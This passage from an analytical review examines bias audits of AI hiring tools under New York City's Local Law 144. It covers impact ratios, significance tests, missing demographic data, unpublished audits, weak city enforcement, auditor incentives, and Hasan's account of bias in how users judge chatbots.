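Lam and colleagues treat the second and third parts as prerequisites for a rigorous disparate impact analysis. Like the 2022 paper, they argue that a company must know which harms its tool might cause before it can choose what to measure. The law's minimum requirements allow these additions, but with them the verdict is mainly about how well the company has examined and managed the tool. A tool that selects every group at the same rate can fail because nobody at the company is accountable for bias, and a tool with unequal rates can pass.

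Even the required ratios depend on the company's choices. An analyst might count someone as selected if they got an interview, or only if they got the job. Harver's platform sorts candidates into "Do Not Recommend", "Recommend" and "Highly Recommend", and customers can change the score bands. The published ratios count everyone above the 50th percentile, the default cutoff for "Recommend", as selected. An employer that interviews only "Highly Recommend" candidates cannot learn from those ratios how the groups fare at its own cutoff.

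The authors use an example to show why the parts of an audit must inform one another. A hiring tool displays candidates in pages, and those on the first page are much more likely to get an interview. The company notes this in its risk assessment. The auditor who reads the assessment should then tell the auditor checking the disparate impact analysis, who has to decide whether the company measured the right outcome.

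Suppose the tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. Their scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But the first page lists only the top 20 candidates, 15 men and five women. That is 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33. If recruiters seldom look further, this second ratio is a much better guide to women's chances. Two auditors working separately could still each approve their part, because the company did identify the risk and did calculate the scoring rates correctly.

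### Impact ratios and significance tests

An impact ratio does not reflect how many people it is based on, so the criteria also call for a significance test wherever the analysis uses selection rates. In this invented example, the second tool has the same rates as the first but a tenth of the applicants.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger sample | 160 of 400 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.75 | 2.73 |
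| Smaller sample | 16 of 40 (40%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The z value is the gap between the two rates divided by the gap that chance alone would typically produce. In the larger sample, the tool selects 250 of 700 people, so the overall rate p is about 0.357. The standard error is √[p(1 − p)(1/400 + 1/300)], or about 0.0366, so z is 0.10/0.0366, or about 2.73. The criteria use tests from the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which monitors hiring by US government contractors. In 2019 guidance, OFCCP treated a z of 2.0 or more, in either direction, as statistically significant, and used Fisher's exact test for fewer than 30 people. By that standard, the gap is significant in the larger sample but not in the sample of 70. The smaller sample's result doesn't show that the tool is fair, because 70 people are too few to rule out a serious disparity.

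In a very large sample, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Harver's tool recommended 54.5% of 164,014 men and 54.0% of 119,242 women. The impact ratio is 0.992, yet the published figures imply a z-score of about 2.3. For this reason, under its guidance, the OFCCP looks for practical as well as statistical significance before enforcement.

Under the 2024 criteria, a tool does not automatically fail because it has a low ratio or a high z. The significance criterion requires only that the company use the right test. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8, the "four-fifths" threshold, as an initial sign of adverse impact. When a ratio is below that threshold, criterion Q.G.1 requires the company to justify why the group is disadvantaged. The tool with a ratio of 0.75 could therefore still pass.

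The criteria in the Harver report require a justification based on the "potential sources" of the result, but under the report's glossary a justification must be a reason with normative force, not just an explanation. Suppose a tool favours unbroken work histories, and more women than men in the applicant pool have taken career breaks. That explains why women do worse, but it justifies the result only if an unbroken history matters for the job. OFCCP required firmer evidence from contractors. If a test had an adverse impact, they had to show through validation studies that it measured or predicted something important to the job, and a vendor's assurance that the test was "validated" was not enough.

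Some of the federal rules behind these calculations may disappear. Local Law 144 takes its racial and sex categories from reports that employers file with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending those reports. According to the National Law Review, the commission also plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines on selection procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule, with final action projected for November 2026. Auditors could still calculate the same ratios, but the city might have to define the categories itself.

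Missing data also limit the ratios. Harver did not know the race or ethnicity of 317,513 of its roughly 475,000 applicants, so its racial impact ratios, none below 0.91, describe only a third of them. If the other two-thirds fared differently, the true ratios could be higher or lower. Readers can see the gap because the city makes employers publish the number of unknowns. BABL AI states in its report that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free". In the summary for candidates at the front of the same document, pymetrics nevertheless describes the audit as "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased", which the audit does not support.

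## 2023 to 2026: New York's audit law in practice and the limits of an audit

Local Law 144 does not require any particular audit result, so it can protect applicants only if employers publish their audits and somebody acts on them. Researchers have since tried to find the audits, auditors have described how they do their work, and the state has examined how the city enforces the law.

### Missing audits

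In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students checked whether 391 employers had posted audit reports and notices to candidates. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, drew the employers at random from a list consisting mostly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to half an hour, as a determined applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%), with only 11 employers posting both.

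The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use an automated tool, might have decided that its recruiters give the tool's scores too little weight for the law to apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two employers can use the same software and disagree about whether they need an audit.

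The published results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports collected for the study, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, and the employer's lawyers may consider the city's fines a smaller risk.

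Selective publication could produce such figures. Suppose auditors examine 100 employers' tools, and 40 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If all 60 employers with better results publish them, but only five of the other 40 do, then 60 of the 65 published audits (92%) will show no ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues could not prove that this had happened, but they learned of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may have taken the report down because it had stopped using the tool.

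Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to, because an audit contains many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to be counted.

Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each group's selection rate as if every unknown applicant belonged to that group. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of applicants in the most selected group, so the impact ratio is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the rate for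 Black applicants would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If it selected all 50 instead, the rate would be 95/150, or 63%, and the ratio would be 1.27.

Under the worst-case assumption, that the unknown applicants all belong to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That is still too high for a reader to take a published ratio above 0.8 at face value.

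### Weak enforcement

The city has relied on complaints to enforce the law, but Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. Applicants who don't know that a tool has scored them have little reason to complain, and those who do know still cannot tell whether the law covers the tool. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when their paper appeared in 2025.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the state's auditors reviewed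 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed, whereas the city had found one.

The state's review covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the city agreed to adopt most of the review's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.

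### BABL AI's audits

BABL AI produced 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. Only Holistic AI and DCI, with 20% each, produced more. BABL AI's clients included Eightfold AI, whose matching model scores job applicants. BABL AI (2023) said in a letter about the model that it had audited Eightfold's "bias testing assertions" and related documents, which means it checked tests that Eightfold had run on its own model.

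BABL AI continued to audit Eightfold AI's products. According to Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the matching model passed all three parts of the March 2026 audit. A newer product, AI Interviewer, passed a BABL AI audit in June 2026. Eightfold AI disclosed that some of the data were synthetic and said the audit had also compared age groups, which the law does not require.

Gerchick and colleagues criticise an auditor for saying that tools had "passed" when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They don't name the auditor in their text, but the reports they cite are BABL AI's 2023 and 2024 audits of Eightfold's model. They also found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool. The published reports can't show why. Clients may fix problems before the verdict, companies that fail may not publish, or the criteria may be too easy to meet.

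They also question BABL AI's 2024 audit of HackerRank's image analysis system. The audit used test data and found the same selection rate for every group, and they doubt that such results are evidence of how a tool affects real applicants. Brown had already warned readers about the limits of the test data, but anyone who reads only the verdict will miss the warning.

### From true evidence to a fair system

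Someone who reads that a hiring tool has passed its audit may conclude that the tool is fair, but that conclusion depends on several others. The table reconstructs this reasoning, which none of the papers by Hasan and his co-authors sets out in this form.

| Conclusion | What would support it | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The company's evidence is true | The auditor inspects records, interviews staff and watches someone repeat the tests | The company left out results it disliked |
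| The evidence meets every criterion | The auditor judges each criterion separately | The auditor accepted a weak justification |
| The system complies with the law | The criteria match the law's requirements | The criteria omit something the law requires |
| The system is fair | Meeting the law's requirements is enough for fairness | The tool harms a group that the law leaves out |

Lam and colleagues designed the criterion audit to establish compliance, so they have to defend everything in the table up to compliance. Doubts accumulate even over those steps. A reader who is 95% sure that the evidence is true, 95% sure that true evidence would meet the criteria, and 95% sure that meeting the criteria means compliance should be only about 86% sure of all three (0.95³ ≈ 0.857).

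Some of the doubts about evidence come from auditors themselves. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. One auditor said the city gave so little guidance on sampling that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Auditors also reported that some of their peers guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, despite the city's ban. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. Vendors often resisted sharing data, and the law gave auditors little leverage because its duties fall on employers. In one published audit that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the auditor used a random number generator to create the applicants' scores.

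Lam and colleagues accept that auditors must make judgement calls. They also warn that companies could study the published audit criteria and tailor their evidence to pass, though they see no immediate cause for concern. Keeping the criteria secret would make this harder, but then readers of the audit wouldn't know what a pass meant.

An employer can comply with Local Law 144 even if its tool fails the audit, and can break the law despite a pass by not notifying candidates. Brown limited the HackerRank report to the bias audit requirement and did not decide whether the law covers the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same tool.

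The required audit checks fairness by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. A tool could reject every applicant who uses a screen reader without changing any required ratio, provided those applicants were spread evenly across the groups. The figures may also reflect other employers' hiring, because the city allows auditors to pool records from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

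Lam and colleagues don't claim that a compliant tool is fair, and they criticise New York's rule for not requiring anyone to reduce bias. But they also say that audits in general should reassure people that algorithms "mitigate harms and uphold human values". An audit under Local Law 144 can't justify that much reassurance, even if the auditor does everything they recommend.

Vendors have been less careful. One company, Sense, wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues found that the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group, so readers could not check even the statistics behind the claim.

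### What the framework depends on

Lam and colleagues describe three limits that better auditing would not remove. The most basic is that a criterion audit depends on the law or standard behind it. If the requirements are too broad, an audit may lead to no meaningful change, and if they are too narrow, the auditor may complete every required check without helping the people the law is meant to protect. BABL AI's added criteria on governance and risk go beyond the legal minimum, but the firm can't make the city act on what an audit finds.

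An audit also depends on other institutions to write standards, train and certify auditors, and punish those who break the rules. In finance, standard-setters, regulators and courts do much of this work. Lam and colleagues concede that until algorithm auditing has similar oversight, audits under their framework may be poor. The Comptroller's findings support their concern, since the city could not reliably check even whether employers had followed the existing rules.

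Finally, readers need to know what each verdict means. Financial auditors can give four types of opinion, each with a defined meaning. A "disclaimer of opinion", for instance, means that the auditor declines to give an opinion and explains why. The rules for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act also define the possible results: positive, positive with comments, and negative. Local Law 144 requires no overall verdict, and algorithm auditors have no common definitions, so a "pass" from BABL AI may mean something different from one given by another firm.

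### Paying for an audit

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, so it can look for one who is likely to approve its system. Lam and colleagues call this opinion shopping, a term from finance. Suppose a vendor has no racial data for two-thirds of its applicants. One auditor refuses to pass the tool until the vendor investigates, and another accepts the gap and notes it in the report. The vendor can hire the second auditor, and the first loses the fee. Lam and colleagues say that little prevents this in algorithm auditing, and that a firm takes a business risk if its independence rules are stricter than the law requires. A lenient audit can then serve as audit-washing, which distracts from or excuses the harm the audit was supposed to prevent.

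This is an argument about incentives, and Lam and colleagues give no example of a New York employer shopping for an opinion. But the interviews by Groves and colleagues suggest the conditions for it existed. Many auditors had worked with their clients before, and some employers had audited themselves, reasoning that another department was independent. Two interviewees thought the fee could compromise independence. Others wanted more flexibility, including one who needed to work closely with clients to improve their data before a good audit was possible. Wright and colleagues point to a precedent in pollution control, where researchers have found that both regulated firms and the third-party auditors meant to check them reported false data.

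BABL AI charges fixed fees that don't depend on its opinion, according to Eightfold AI. But the law requires an audit every year, and a client that dislikes one verdict can hire another auditor for the next. This puts pressure on every firm that wants repeat business to please its clients. No source here shows that this pressure affected BABL AI's verdicts.

In their 2024 paper, Hasan and his co-authors disclose that they work for BABL AI and that wide adoption of audits is a "business interest" of theirs. They add that their account draws on their experience as auditors and does not represent everyone with a stake in audits. These disclosures are a reason to read the paper with caution, though its warnings about lenient auditors and weak safeguards are unlikely to help sell audits.

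Their answer to the problem of paid audits is accreditation for auditors, public criteria and regulators with real authority. The critics want much the same. Groves and colleagues suggest a body like the one that oversees US financial auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool. Gerchick and colleagues also want clear published rules for turning results into a verdict, and cite Lam and colleagues in support. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how far to trust a pass before such institutions exist. The critics have the better case here, because the need for future safeguards doesn't justify trusting a verdict reached without them.

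However, oversight may only move the doubt elsewhere, a problem Michael Power called the "regress of mistrust". Something like this has happened in New York, where auditors checked the vendors, academics checked the auditors, and the Comptroller checked the city department that was supposed to check the employers.

The regress has had some value, since the outside researchers and the Comptroller both found problems that others had missed. Gerchick and colleagues also released their data and code, so anyone can check their calculations rather than trust them. But the applicant records on which the audits were based remain confidential.

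Another approach is to test a review method before relying on it. The 2026 paper *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* tests its assurance process on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing. Two systems are too few to show that the process is reliable, but the papers by Hasan and his co-authors offer no evidence of this kind.

### Hasan on bias and chatbots

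Hasan defines bias in an August 2024 essay for the Blog of the APA, which he wrote alone and which does not discuss bias audits. Following Kelly (2023), he takes bias to be a more or less systematic departure from a "genuine norm of correctness". The norm might be accuracy or a rule about reasoning, such as believing what the evidence supports. Someone who curses a broken dishwasher as if it were malicious is not biased in this sense, because they don't mean it literally.

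The definition helps explain why an impact ratio can't settle whether a hiring tool is biased, though Hasan does not apply it to hiring tools himself. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, whether that difference is bias depends on a norm, such as selecting the applicants who would do the job best. Equal rates don't rule out bias either. If the women who apply are better qualified on average, a tool that selects men and women at the same rate may be systematically underrating the women.

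The essay is about a bias in how people judge chatbots. Hasan imagines a friend, Kareem, who knows that ChatGPT is not conscious but still finds it hard not to say that it "knows" or "infers" things. We would expect fluent answers from a program whether it understands a question or only predicts text, so they are weak evidence of understanding. In epistemology, a defeater is a fact that undermines the support for a belief. Hasan fears that few users will know the relevant defeaters, which are technical, and that even fewer will remember them during a conversation.

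He supports this with mistakes that ChatGPT made in May 2024. In one, it apparently counted two people, Jake and Yasmin, as living with themselves. Such examples are now mainly of historical interest, because by late 2026 the leading models could prove famous open conjectures in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Hasan's point about fluency still holds despite these advances, but another part of his case needs to be tested on current models. He argued that the models of 2024 probably lacked stable inner states like human beliefs, because small changes to a prompt could produce very different answers. Even in 2024, Hasan acknowledged careful arguments by Goldstein and Levinstein that language models meet the main criteria for mental representation. He replied that a model could represent something without representing what people mean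 by the same words.
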